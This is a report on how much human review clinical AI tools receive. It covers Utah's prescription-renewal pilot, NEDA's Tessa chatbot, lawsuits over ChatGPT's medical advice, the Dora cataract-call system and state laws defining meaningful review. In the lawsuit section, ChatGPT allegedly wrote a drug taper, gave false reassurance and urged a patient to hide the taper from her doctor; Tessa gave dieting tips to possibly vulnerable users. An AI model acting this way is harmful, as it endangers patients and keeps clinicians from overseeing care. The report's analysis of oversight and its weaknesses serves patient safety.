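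The bounds also apply to the average across all renewals, so the error rate for dangerous drugs could be higher. Phase one covers 250 patients and 192 drugs, so it may include no patients for some drugs. If one patient in 50 takes a blood thinner (an assumed share), phase one includes five such patients. Five renewals without a serious error are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. Politico reported that the agreement required 250 reviews for each class of medicine. If it had, the bound for blood thinners as a group would have been 1.2%.

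Phase two is the most informative part of the plan. It covers four times as many patients as phase one, and it is the first phase in which a mistake can reach a patient, because doctors review prescriptions after the software issues them. The state says this review will happen soon afterward, but the agreement sets no deadline. A physician who reviews a bad renewal the same afternoon can often cancel it before the patient collects it.

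If one renewal in 1,000 had a serious error, 10,000 renewals in phase three would include about ten. A 10% sample would have a 37% chance of including none of them, and on average nine of the ten patients would be outside the sample. Physicians would have to read about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious error, and a 10% sample would reach that number only after about 30,000 renewals. The sample is also monthly, so a patient with a 30-day supply may finish it before anybody reads the case.

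Sampling is even worse at showing that the software has changed. If an update doubled the rate of serious errors, the expected number in a sample of 1,000 would rise from one to two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Changes are likely, because Doctronic wants to use the "overly cautious" cases to improve the system. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The Office said that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it wasn't rushing to reduce it. That seems right, since a looser rule would approve some of the 87 harmless requests per 1,000 but probably also some of the 193 that needed a doctor. The earlier reviews would also no longer apply to the version in use.

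A better sample would include a larger share of the riskier renewals. If blood thinners make up one renewal in 50, reviewing all of them plus 5% of everything else takes 690 reviews per 10,000 renewals. A 10% random sample would take 1,000 reviews but cover only about 20 of the 200 blood thinner renewals, and many of the other reviews would be of antihistamines and vitamins.

### What patients gain

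Many people go without medicine because they can't get a prescription renewed in time. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate linking failure to take medicine as prescribed (non-adherence) to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The office also reports that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that new patients in the state may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The software could shorten that wait to minutes.

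Only some of the 125,000 deaths are related to renewals. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including for people who can't afford the drug. Faster renewals won't do much to help people who stop because of side effects or forget. In April, the Office said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough questions.

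Patients could have most of those benefits with a doctor still checking each renewal. They need no appointment in phase one either, and they can answer the questions at midnight in their own language. Removing the check makes the service faster and cheaper, but speed matters less here than for emergency advice, because a patient who asks a week before the tablets run out can wait a day. If a patient has already run out, Utah lets pharmacists dispense an emergency supply of many medicines without the prescriber's approval, generally for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. A service could direct patients to that supply while a doctor checks the renewal.

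The cost of these checks is a harder problem. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour and a careful check takes two minutes, each check costs $5, which is more than the $4 fee. The service would have to charge more or find other funding. Adding the $5 to the fee would bring it to $9, still far less than a $39 video visit, though the increase would matter to some patients with several prescriptions.

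### The licensing board's call to suspend the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, wrote on 20 April to ask that the pilot be suspended immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and they objected to treating renewals as routine. In their view, each renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without such a review may spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

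The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), says that several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch, that the company reports monthly, and that the state can change or cancel the agreement at any time. Its main argument is that the pilot is already safe because a physician reviews every renewal in phase one.

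That was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but it doesn't answer the board's main objection, which applies to phases two and three, when the plan removes the safeguard of prior review.

The two sides also compare the software with different things. The board describes how a renewal should work, with a clinician reassessing the patient. The Office says in its memorandum that a covering clinician often works through a queue and approves requests with little individual review. If that is accurate, software that asks every patient about side effects and other drugs could be safer than current practice. The Office concedes that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited. A trial that randomly assigned requests to the software or to patients' usual clinics and counted serious medication errors would be more informative than agreement rates.

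The board's worry about missing information has better support, partly from the state itself. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected. The state's memorandum lists what they leave out, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, and a hospital note saying that a doctor has stopped the drug. It mentions a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which could make the antidepressant unsafe to continue without a review. The state also admits that this information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot treats.

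The Office considered requiring either access to the patient's medical record or a free video visit. It rejected this because many of the people who most need the service have no regular provider and so may have no record to retrieve. Instead it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two and note the reason if they decline. One reason for this recommendation was that a physician still reviewed every renewal in phase one, which won't be the case in later phases.

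The same memorandum proposed stricter rules for some drugs after members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns in public:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software should ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures. Any "yes" should go to a physician. Patients should also see a physician at about 90 days, with reviews twice a year after that.
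- It should never renew a short course of steroids by itself, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician by day 60.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

These proposals support the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it sooner. Experts had removed several risky drugs before launch, but flecainide was still on the list. According to the memorandum, the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but the memorandum also includes a request for laboratory results for some of the listed drugs. The new rules may still have gaps, because the memorandum doesn't mention two drugs on the original list: ticagrelor, which also prevents clots and can cause bleeding, and the diuretic furosemide.

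Other critics worry that patients will lose the other benefits of a renewal visit. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News (*Paging Dr. Algorithm*) that patients who come in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then works out whether the drug is responsible. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care. This loss is real for patients who have a doctor and would have gone, but it matters less for those who would otherwise have gone without the drug. The agreement also requires a visit eventually.

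The article also criticised the lack of plans for independent evaluation or to publish Doctronic's own findings. The state has since published the five-month results and begun an independent review. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. By August, the Office and the board had set up a joint working group.

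### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more health pilots. The one most like Doctronic's uses August AI's software to renew existing prescriptions for stable adults. It starts with about 148 drugs, lower-risk ones first, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The state says this agreement improves access to medical records, clarifies liability and adds outside evaluators, three areas in which critics had found Doctronic's agreement lacking. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the software also screens for suicidal thoughts, and that clinicians will at first review renewals before they are issued, but in later phases only afterwards.

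Expect Fitness, a telehealth company, will use AI to plan exercises for women with pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth. Its software uses a questionnaire to assign a diagnosis code, then drafts a home exercise plan based on that code. Licensed physical therapists will review the plans in the first phase. If the questionnaire misses something, a therapist may approve exercises for the wrong problem.

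Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its software can prescribe a drug to someone who has never taken it. Adults with mild to moderate acne upload photos of their face, and the software chooses from a fixed list of creams and gels. The agreement excludes severe acne, oral drugs, and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Two Utah physicians will review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Physicians will then review prescriptions after the software has issued them, for about 500 patients according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, or 400 according to Cybernews, before oversight is reduced further. The figures would agree if the 500 includes the first 100.

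A renewal has two safeguards that a first prescription lacks. A clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has already taken it, so an allergy or intolerable side effect has probably appeared. Nolla's software, by contrast, has to recognise acne in a photo and notice when a rash is something else. It therefore needs more evidence than Doctronic's for the same number of reviews, but it will have less. Even with no serious errors in 100 patients, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 3%.

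Still, the harm from an error depends more on the drug than on whether the prescription is new. A wrong acne cream may irritate the skin, but Nolla checks on patients weekly, so somebody should notice within days. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban can cause a bleed in the brain. By the earlier formula, a first prescription for a mild cream may need prior review less than the tenth renewal of apixaban does.

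That argument holds only while the list stays short. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of "scope creep", where a company significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at first. Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs to Doctronic's list once the company has shown that its system is safe. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he would like to treat patients as young as 13 and that the company is exploring birth control.

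A good record with acne creams would be little evidence about that last step. Nolla's first 100 patients will test whether the software can recognise spots in a photo, not whether it asks a woman who wants the combined pill if she ever sees zigzag lights before a headache.

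## What happens when a service drops human review to reach more patients?

Utah plans to withdraw doctors from Doctronic's prescription renewals in stages and has published results from the first stage. Other services have been less careful. In 2023 a US charity closed its helpline and promoted a chatbot that gave dieting tips to visitors who might have eating disorders. General chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people without a clinician checking the answers. But some services have measured the results as they expanded automation, including an automated caller for eye patients in England.

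### A helpline closes and a chatbot stays

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a US helpline where volunteers answered calls, texts and messages. By 2023, growing demand had put more strain on its staff, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Some people contacted the helpline repeatedly because they had nobody else to talk to.

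NEDA dismissed the helpline's four or five paid employees in March. The Guardian's *US eating disorder helpline takes down AI chatbot over harmful advice* (2023) reports that they had unionized and that union members say NEDA fired them days after the union election result became official. So reaching more people may not have been NEDA's only motive.

NEDA then promoted Tessa, a chatbot that had been on its website since February 2022. NEDA's chief executive, Elizabeth Thompson, said Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*. But Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that NEDA had announced a plan to replace the helpline with Tessa.

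In late May, Sharon Maxwell, who campaigns against weight stigma, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, about losing weight. It suggested that she weigh herself weekly, measure her body fat with skinfold calipers and track calories, though it also warned against rapid weight loss and recommended seeking professional advice. NEDA first dismissed her account, then deleted its denial when evidence supported her, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA had taken Tessa offline by 31 May, leaving people who used to message a volunteer without either the helpline or the chatbot.

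The clinical decision here was what treatment advice to give. Many people who want to lose weight could follow the same tips safely, but someone recovering from anorexia may take "track your calories" as permission to start starving herself again. A volunteer on an eating disorder helpline would have that risk in mind from the start of a call. Nobody knows how many people received such advice from Tessa, or whether it made any of them ill.

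### What Tessa's trial had tested

Researchers had designed Tessa for a much narrower job. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based program to prevent eating disorders in adult women at risk. Thompson said a randomised trial had tested it with 700 women over three years. The program reduced the women's concerns about weight and shape and may also prevent some eating disorders, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*.

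| | Tessa in the trial | Tessa on NEDA's website in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adult women at risk of an eating disorder | Any visitor, possibly including people already ill |
| Task | Eight ten-minute conversations about body image | Also answered questions about losing weight |
| Software | Mostly scripted replies | A later version with added AI features |

The weight-loss advice came from the AI features, which Michigan Public (2023) says were added later. The trial result therefore didn't apply to the software that gave the advice.

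The upgrade doesn't explain all of Tessa's failures. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it also used a proprietary AI algorithm. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" WHYY also reports that Tessa's developers had published studies showing that it could miss red flags, such as a user's plan to starve herself. Tessa could have helped 700 women on average and still given a few of them dangerous replies.

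A staffed helpline could have limited the damage from both kinds of mistake. A user who got a strange answer could have contacted a volunteer, and NEDA could have sent all users to the volunteers when it switched Tessa off.

### Chatbots that never had a reviewer

ChatGPT had no clinician review to drop. About 300 million people ask it about health every week. If each had one conversation and a clinician spent a minute reviewing it, the reviews would take 5 million hours a week, the full-time work of 125,000 clinicians. Reviewing only 1% of the conversations, for five minutes each, would still take 6,250 clinicians working full time.

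OpenAI therefore couldn't realistically have had clinicians review everything, but it could limit which decisions the chatbot makes. Three sets of lawsuits from 2026 claim that the company should have done more to protect users. The accounts below are the plaintiffs' allegations.

**Winters v. OpenAI.** Scott Winters, the Florida man with the pulmonary embolism, had uploaded laboratory results and scans to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. In June 2025 he had repeated dizzy spells, one of which made him stop mid-sermon. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his allegation that ChatGPT told him to recover at home in a recliner and that he would need eight to ten more episodes before his condition was serious. Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* reports that ChatGPT reassured him when he asked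 about groin pain on the morning of the embolism in July.

Most of these exchanges involve judging urgency and offering reassurance. But Winters makes two claims about the cause of his embolism that are hard to reconcile. He says he had symptoms of it for six weeks, while his complaint says doctors concluded that prolonged immobility had probably caused it. If the embolism came first, the main mistake was misjudging urgency, but if the weeks in the recliner caused it, the treatment advice was also dangerous.

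OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. He also said that blaming chatbots alone for such mishaps is misguided and could keep people from useful tools.

**Wan v. OpenAI.** Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since she was 14. She worried that her medicine, lamotrigine, affected her speech and would hurt her in job interviews. Her parents allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o drew up a schedule that cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. She died in February, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October.

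The main decision was about stopping a medicine, but reassurance also mattered. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that The New York Times read more than 270,000 of the messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she had expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times. In their last exchange, on 11 February, she asked about a headache, and ChatGPT allegedly answered that it wasn't dangerous and that her brain was recovering.

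Wan had doctors who could have caught the mistake. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that her neurologist told The New York Times he wouldn't have considered taking her off the drug. But her parents allege that ChatGPT advised her not to mention the taper at an appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have revealed it. If so, the advice also prevented the later checks that would normally limit the harm from an error.

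OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that the model is no longer available and that newer ones are better at recognising when somebody needs urgent help. The point about newer models is fair, but ChatGPT Health, which ran on one, still under-triaged some emergencies when researchers tested it in January. No court has ruled on the allegations, and Wan might have reduced the dose without a chatbot.

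Her parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI could have made advice about prescription medicines off-limits. They note that OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give less weight to the guidance on regulated medical advice. A complete ban might have stopped ChatGPT from drawing up the schedule, but it might also have stopped it from telling her that quitting an epilepsy drug is dangerous and to ring her neurologist. A rule against writing such schedules would be narrower and probably safer.

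On 14 October, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. The suits mostly concern children's safety, but Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, according to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Iowa's petition cites parents who say their teenage son was killed by a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe, HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports.

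OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. According to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, all the incidents may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers.

If the allegations are true, these cases show how unreviewed advice can injure someone. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well, or ended badly without a lawsuit.

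### Dora: a narrow tool with measured outcomes

Dora, the automated system that calls cataract patients, provides the best evidence that a service can use much less clinician time without obvious harm to patients.

Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, tested the first version at Imperial College Healthcare in London and at Oxford's hospitals. An ophthalmologist listened to each call and could take over. Without seeing Dora's decision, the ophthalmologist also decided whether the patient needed further review. The results for the 195 completed calls were:

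| | Ophthalmologist: review | Ophthalmologist: discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Dora: review | 60 | 18 |
| Dora: discharge | 4 | 113 |

Dora's sensitivity was 94% (60 out of 64; confidence interval 85% to 98%), and its specificity was 86% (113 out of 131; 79% to 92%). When a clinician rang the four patients it missed, none needed further review.

These figures compare Dora with an ophthalmologist who heard the same call, so they leave out problems that neither could detect by phone. Of the 117 patients Dora would have discharged, 11 later needed an unexpected change in their care, such as new eye drops or another appointment. The ophthalmologist would have discharged all 11 too. Of the patients both wanted to review, 21 needed a change. So Dora picked out roughly two thirds of the patients known to have needed one (21 of 32), and the ophthalmologists did no better over the phone. The estimate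 is rough because clinicians didn't examine everybody.

The number of missed problems depends heavily on how many patients somebody examines afterwards.

| Where | Whom clinicians examined afterwards | Patients with a problem that Dora missed |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial, trial | Everyone Dora passed | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| Oxford, trial | About half of those Dora passed | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Maastricht, trial | Everyone, at four weeks | 4 of 98 called (4%) |
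| Oxford and Buckinghamshire, routine use | Mainly those who came back | About 2 of 767 (0.3%) |

The first two rows count only changes made at planned appointments, so they leave out the eleventh patient in the UK trial, whose return was unplanned. Even among patients whom clinicians examined, the rate of changes was higher at Imperial than in Oxford (7 of 37 against 3 of 39), but with so few patients the difference could be due to chance.

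The last row comes from *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant*. In it, Higham, Sideri and colleagues followed the first seven months of routine use at each of two hospital groups. The 0.3% figure covers only the two weeks after the call, while the UK trial followed patients for three months after surgery. The figure is good evidence that patients who pass rarely come back soon with a problem, but weak evidence that their eyes are healthy.

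Most of the missed problems were probably minor. In the Maastricht study, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, three of the four patients had inflammation but no symptoms, and mild inflammation may settle without treatment. But one of those three also had a fragment of the old lens left in the eye, which can cause lasting damage. Clinicians found the fragment only by examining the eye with a slit lamp, a type of microscope.

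In the Maastricht study, Dora's sensitivity one week after surgery was 100% compared with a clinician's own phone call. This is weak evidence that Dora catches problems, because only one patient in that comparison had one. Dora flagged that patient and 50 others, so its specificity was 42%.

Staff from Ufonia, which makes Dora, were among the researchers in all three studies. In the UK trial, Dora's decisions were compared with those of two ophthalmologists who both held posts at Ufonia, although they didn't know Dora's decisions when they made their own.

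### Why Dora worked where Tessa failed

The hospitals chose patients who were unlikely to have problems. Complications follow only 1–2% of cataract operations, and the hospitals excluded patients with complicated surgery or serious difficulty communicating. Dora also treats uncertainty as a reason for concern, so patients don't pass if it can't establish whether they have a symptom or can't answer their question.

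In routine use, a clinician called patients who didn't pass within 48 hours and could bring them in for an examination. Those who passed could still call the emergency eye clinic or see an optometrist. NEDA had dismissed the people who might have given Tessa's users similar help.

The hospitals also kept some human review when they used Dora. In Higham and colleagues' evaluation, a clinician read a summary of every call before discharging the patient, and trained staff at Ufonia checked at least 10% of the calls. The results support replacing a clinician's phone call with software, but they can't show what would happen if nobody read the summaries.

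### The argument from access

People who defend unreviewed tools can reply that most patients don't have the option of a prompt, careful doctor. KFF found that some people turn to AI because they have no regular provider or can't get an appointment. If the alternative is waiting weeks or getting no care, a tool that makes mistakes can still save lives.

In an invented example, 1,000 people have a condition that needs prompt care. A chatbot correctly tells 85% of them to get it, and 80% of those who would otherwise have stayed at home follow that advice. The chatbot wrongly reassures the other 15%, and half of those who would otherwise have sought care stay at home.

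| Would have sought care anyway | Gain care because of the tool | Lose care because of the tool | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 272 | 45 | 227 more get care |
| 950 of 1,000 | 34 | 71 | 37 fewer get care |

The tool does more good than harm if fewer than about 90% of people would have sought care anyway, even though it misses 15% of serious cases. In the first row, a regulator who kept it off the market until clinicians could review every answer would protect 45 people but leave 272 at home. The harm to the 45 is easier to notice than the benefit to the 272, because the 45 might sue and many of the 272 would never know that the tool had helped them.

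Dora has been used in both situations. Before Oxford's hospitals introduced it, they discharged about two thirds of cataract patients on the day of surgery without a planned hospital review, so for those patients the automated call was an extra check. In Buckinghamshire, a nurse or doctor had rung every patient, and Dora replaced those calls.

The argument depends on whether the tool improves what people do. There is little evidence that general chatbots do this. In Bean and colleagues' trial of models from 2024, chatbot users were no better at choosing the right level of care than a control group that mostly searched the web. People without a doctor can usually search the web, so a chatbot should often be compared with a search engine.

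Scripted tools have better evidence, including Tessa's original trial. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, ran a randomised trial of a rule-based chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. They set out to measure eating disorder symptoms, depression and anxiety, which are better evidence of whether access helps than the number of conversations or satisfied users. But a trial of one scripted session isn't enough to justify an open-ended chatbot, as NEDA's experience shows.

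Lack of access to care also explains only some chatbot use. Wan had a neurologist, and Winters had received enough medical care to have scans to upload. For people like them, a chatbot is an alternative to a doctor as well as to no care.

HPPR reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. Bird said the attorneys general "refuse to accept that". Altman's position isn't unreasonable in itself, since nearly every medicine involves such a trade. But drug companies have to measure a medicine's benefits and harms before selling it, and nobody has done that for general chatbots.

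### How oversight thins before it disappears

A service rarely needs to decide to abolish review. It can reach nearly the same point through small changes that each seem reasonable.

The first change is usually that each clinician covers more patients. Dora's calls last about seven and a half minutes on average, so a nurse making similar calls could reach about eight patients an hour. A nurse who instead read summaries of Dora's calls could cover 60 an hour, if each summary took a minute. This change is documented in Buckinghamshire, where Dora's calls and summaries replaced clinicians' calls. But a summary contains less information than the call. Two patients in Maastricht mentioned floaters, but Dora missed this, asked again and recorded that they had none, so a clinician who read only the summaries would have had no reason to doubt them.

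The next change could be approval by default, where the software closes a case unless somebody objects. There is no evidence that Dora's hospitals have done this, but a manager could easily argue for it. In routine use, about two of the 767 patients who passed needed an unexpected change within two weeks. A nurse who reads hundreds of summaries without finding a problem will reasonably doubt that reading them helps. She may well be right, because a summary can't show inflammation that the patient doesn't feel. The danger is that the clinic applies the same reasoning to the callbacks, where clinicians do find problems.

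After that, a service can move from reading every case to sampling, as Utah plans to do for renewals. Sampling is poor at detecting changes in the software, and Dora is already changing. Oxford University Hospitals now uses an updated version by default for thousands of cataract patients, and also uses Dora to screen people before surgery. Ufonia's next version of Dora will use a language model for the conversation, according to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*. Unlike NEDA, the developers plan to test that version in a clinical trial first, and to keep both the clinicians' review and the fixed algorithm that decides who passes.

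The hardest change to reverse is the loss of staff who could take over. Suppose a clinic follows up 1,000 patients a month. If nurses ring every patient for seven and a half minutes, they need 125 hours. With Dora, they might spend a minute on each of the 1,000 summaries and call back 370 patients, which would take about 63 hours. If the clinic cuts its nursing hours to match and a faulty update then forces it to switch Dora off, it can ring only about half of its patients. NEDA ended up worse off than this clinic, with nobody to take over.

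Reducing human review can also make it harder to notice that there is too little of it. Clinicians who no longer speak to patients lose their main chance to hear about problems that the software misses. Reviewers already overlook many errors when they read every draft, and a service that reviews less will find fewer errors even if it makes as many. Its reports could therefore look better while its care gets worse. This is plausible, but none of these cases proves that it has happened.

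### What incident reports would miss

Incident reporting works when somebody notices the harm, connects it to the tool and knows whom to tell. Tessa's advice became known because a campaigner tested the tool and publicised its answers. A user with an eating disorder might have welcomed advice on losing weight and seen no reason to complain.

Deaths can be even harder to connect to a chatbot. The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to epilepsy, which would have seemed a complete explanation if nobody had read her messages. If someone stays home after false reassurance from a chatbot and dies of a heart attack, the records will usually list only the heart attack. The company may not know that the person died, and the family may not know they had consulted a chatbot.

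Reports also miss people who never used the tool successfully. Of 1,580 eligible patients in Higham and colleagues' evaluation, 222 didn't answer Dora's calls, and the hospitals discharged most of them after looking at their notes. Another 145 answered but didn't finish the call. The 0.3% figure is based on 767 patients and excludes these 367 people, almost a quarter of those eligible. If hearing loss or confusion kept some of them from completing the call, they may also have found it harder to report a problem.

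Higham and colleagues avoided some of these problems by searching hospital records for three months after surgery, whether or not anyone had complained. General chatbots have mostly had no access to such records. ChatGPT's health mode now lets users connect their records, so OpenAI could ask users for permission to check how many of them went to hospital within a week after ChatGPT told them to stay at home.

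## What does the law count as human review, and who is liable?

Several laws now require a clinician to review what AI tools tell patients, or reward clinics that arrange a review, but few define what counts as a review. A doctor who approves 100 messages an hour would probably satisfy some of these laws. Utah has drafted a stricter definition that would exclude that doctor's approvals, as well as the checks planned for the later phases of the state's own prescription pilots.

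### Utah's definition of meaningful review

On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilots, posted a draft law called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance". The Office worked on it with a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, for the legislature's 2027 session, and calls the text "not set in stone", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes:

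- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision".
- A directive system carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, following an approved written protocol.
- An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review".

Directive and autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the kind of temporary contract that Doctronic has with the state.

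To count as meaningful, a review must happen before the patient receives the output. A licensed provider must judge "the specific output for the specific individual" and be free to change or reject it. The draft also lists five practices that don't count. The table applies them to the woman with the headache, whose clinic's assistant has written, "This can wait until your appointment on Thursday."

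| Practice that doesn't count | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking a sample of outputs | A doctor reads one message in ten, and hers isn't among them. |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | A doctor reads the message at five o'clock, three hours after she did. |
| Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete | A nurse sees that every box has an entry, including "speed of onset: unknown", and approves the message. |
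| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | The message waits in a doctor's queue for ten minutes, then sends itself. |
| Review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | A doctor approves the message as one of 100 that hour, or sees it without the woman's own words. |

The nurse in the third example never judged whether the advice was right, though a clinic might think she had reviewed it because she looked at this patient's form before the message went out. The unknown onset was the best reason to stop the message.

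A regulator could check the software's settings and logs for the first four practices. For the fifth, it would have to judge how much time is enough. At 100 messages an hour, a doctor has 36 seconds for each, which is less than the 42 seconds needed just to read an average GPT-4 draft in Chen and colleagues' study. That is clearly too little time, but a clinic and a regulator could easily disagree about 40 messages an hour.

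Of the forms of oversight ranked at the start, only prior review would count. Live supervision like AMIE's in Boston wouldn't, because the patient reads each reply at once and the chat continues unless the physician interrupts. Doctronic's renewals get meaningful review in phase one but not afterwards. (Utah has since amended that agreement, so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can leave phase one, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.)

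Dora is harder to classify. A clinician reads a summary of every call before discharging the patient, but in Maastricht the software recorded no floaters for two patients who had mentioned them. A regulator would have to decide whether a summary that can be wrong in this way gives the clinician enough information.

The definition works badly for emergency advice, which shouldn't wait for review. If telling the woman to go to hospital at once counts as a clinical action, an assistant that does so before a doctor has read the message is a directive system, which needs a state agreement. A clinic without an agreement would have to hold the advice until a doctor had read the message. The legislature could avoid this by exempting emergency advice if the system alerts a clinician at the same time.

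Hospitals would also have to keep a written record for each AI tool, covering its version and class, the patients it is used for, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review that output, who is told about failures and who is legally responsible. They may struggle to find out how well a tool works. Nonalgorithmic reports that, from 28 December, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how predictive tools were built and how they perform.

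### What California, Illinois and Colorado require

California's main law on doctors doesn't specifically require them to tell patients that they use AI, as the Medical Board of California (2026) explains. *AB-3030 Health care services* (California Legislature, 2024), a separate act in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. They must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

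The act doesn't define "read and reviewed", so the doctor who spends 36 seconds on each message can probably remove the notice. The patient then loses a reason to be careful, even though the review may have added very little. The act also doesn't require the reviewer to have expertise in the patient's problem. Anyone licensed under the state's healing arts code qualifies, so in principle a dental hygienist could approve a message about a headache. Medical assistants, who handled AI drafts in one of the pilots described earlier, wouldn't qualify because California doesn't license them.

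From 1 January 2027, a second California law, AB 1979, bars clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform" clinical functions reserved for licensed people, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). It also requires them to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. The law's effect will depend largely on whether an AI acts "independently" when a doctor approves its diagnosis without reading it.

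The two acts also treat scheduling differently. AB 3030 exempts it entirely, so a message that moves Thursday's visit to next month needs no notice, even though postponing the visit may be a clinical decision. AB 1979 excludes appointment management from its definition of clinical decision support only when doing the task independently doesn't require a professional licence. AB 1979's rule is better because it depends on the decision being made rather than the name of the task.

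Illinois and Colorado have stricter rules for therapy. Under Illinois's 2025 law, a licensed therapist may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Colorado's law, in force since August 2026, has the same requirement for treatment plans but allows AI to take part in therapeutic conversations if the provider is present in real time (Sheppard, *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders In Regulating The Use Of AI*, 2026).

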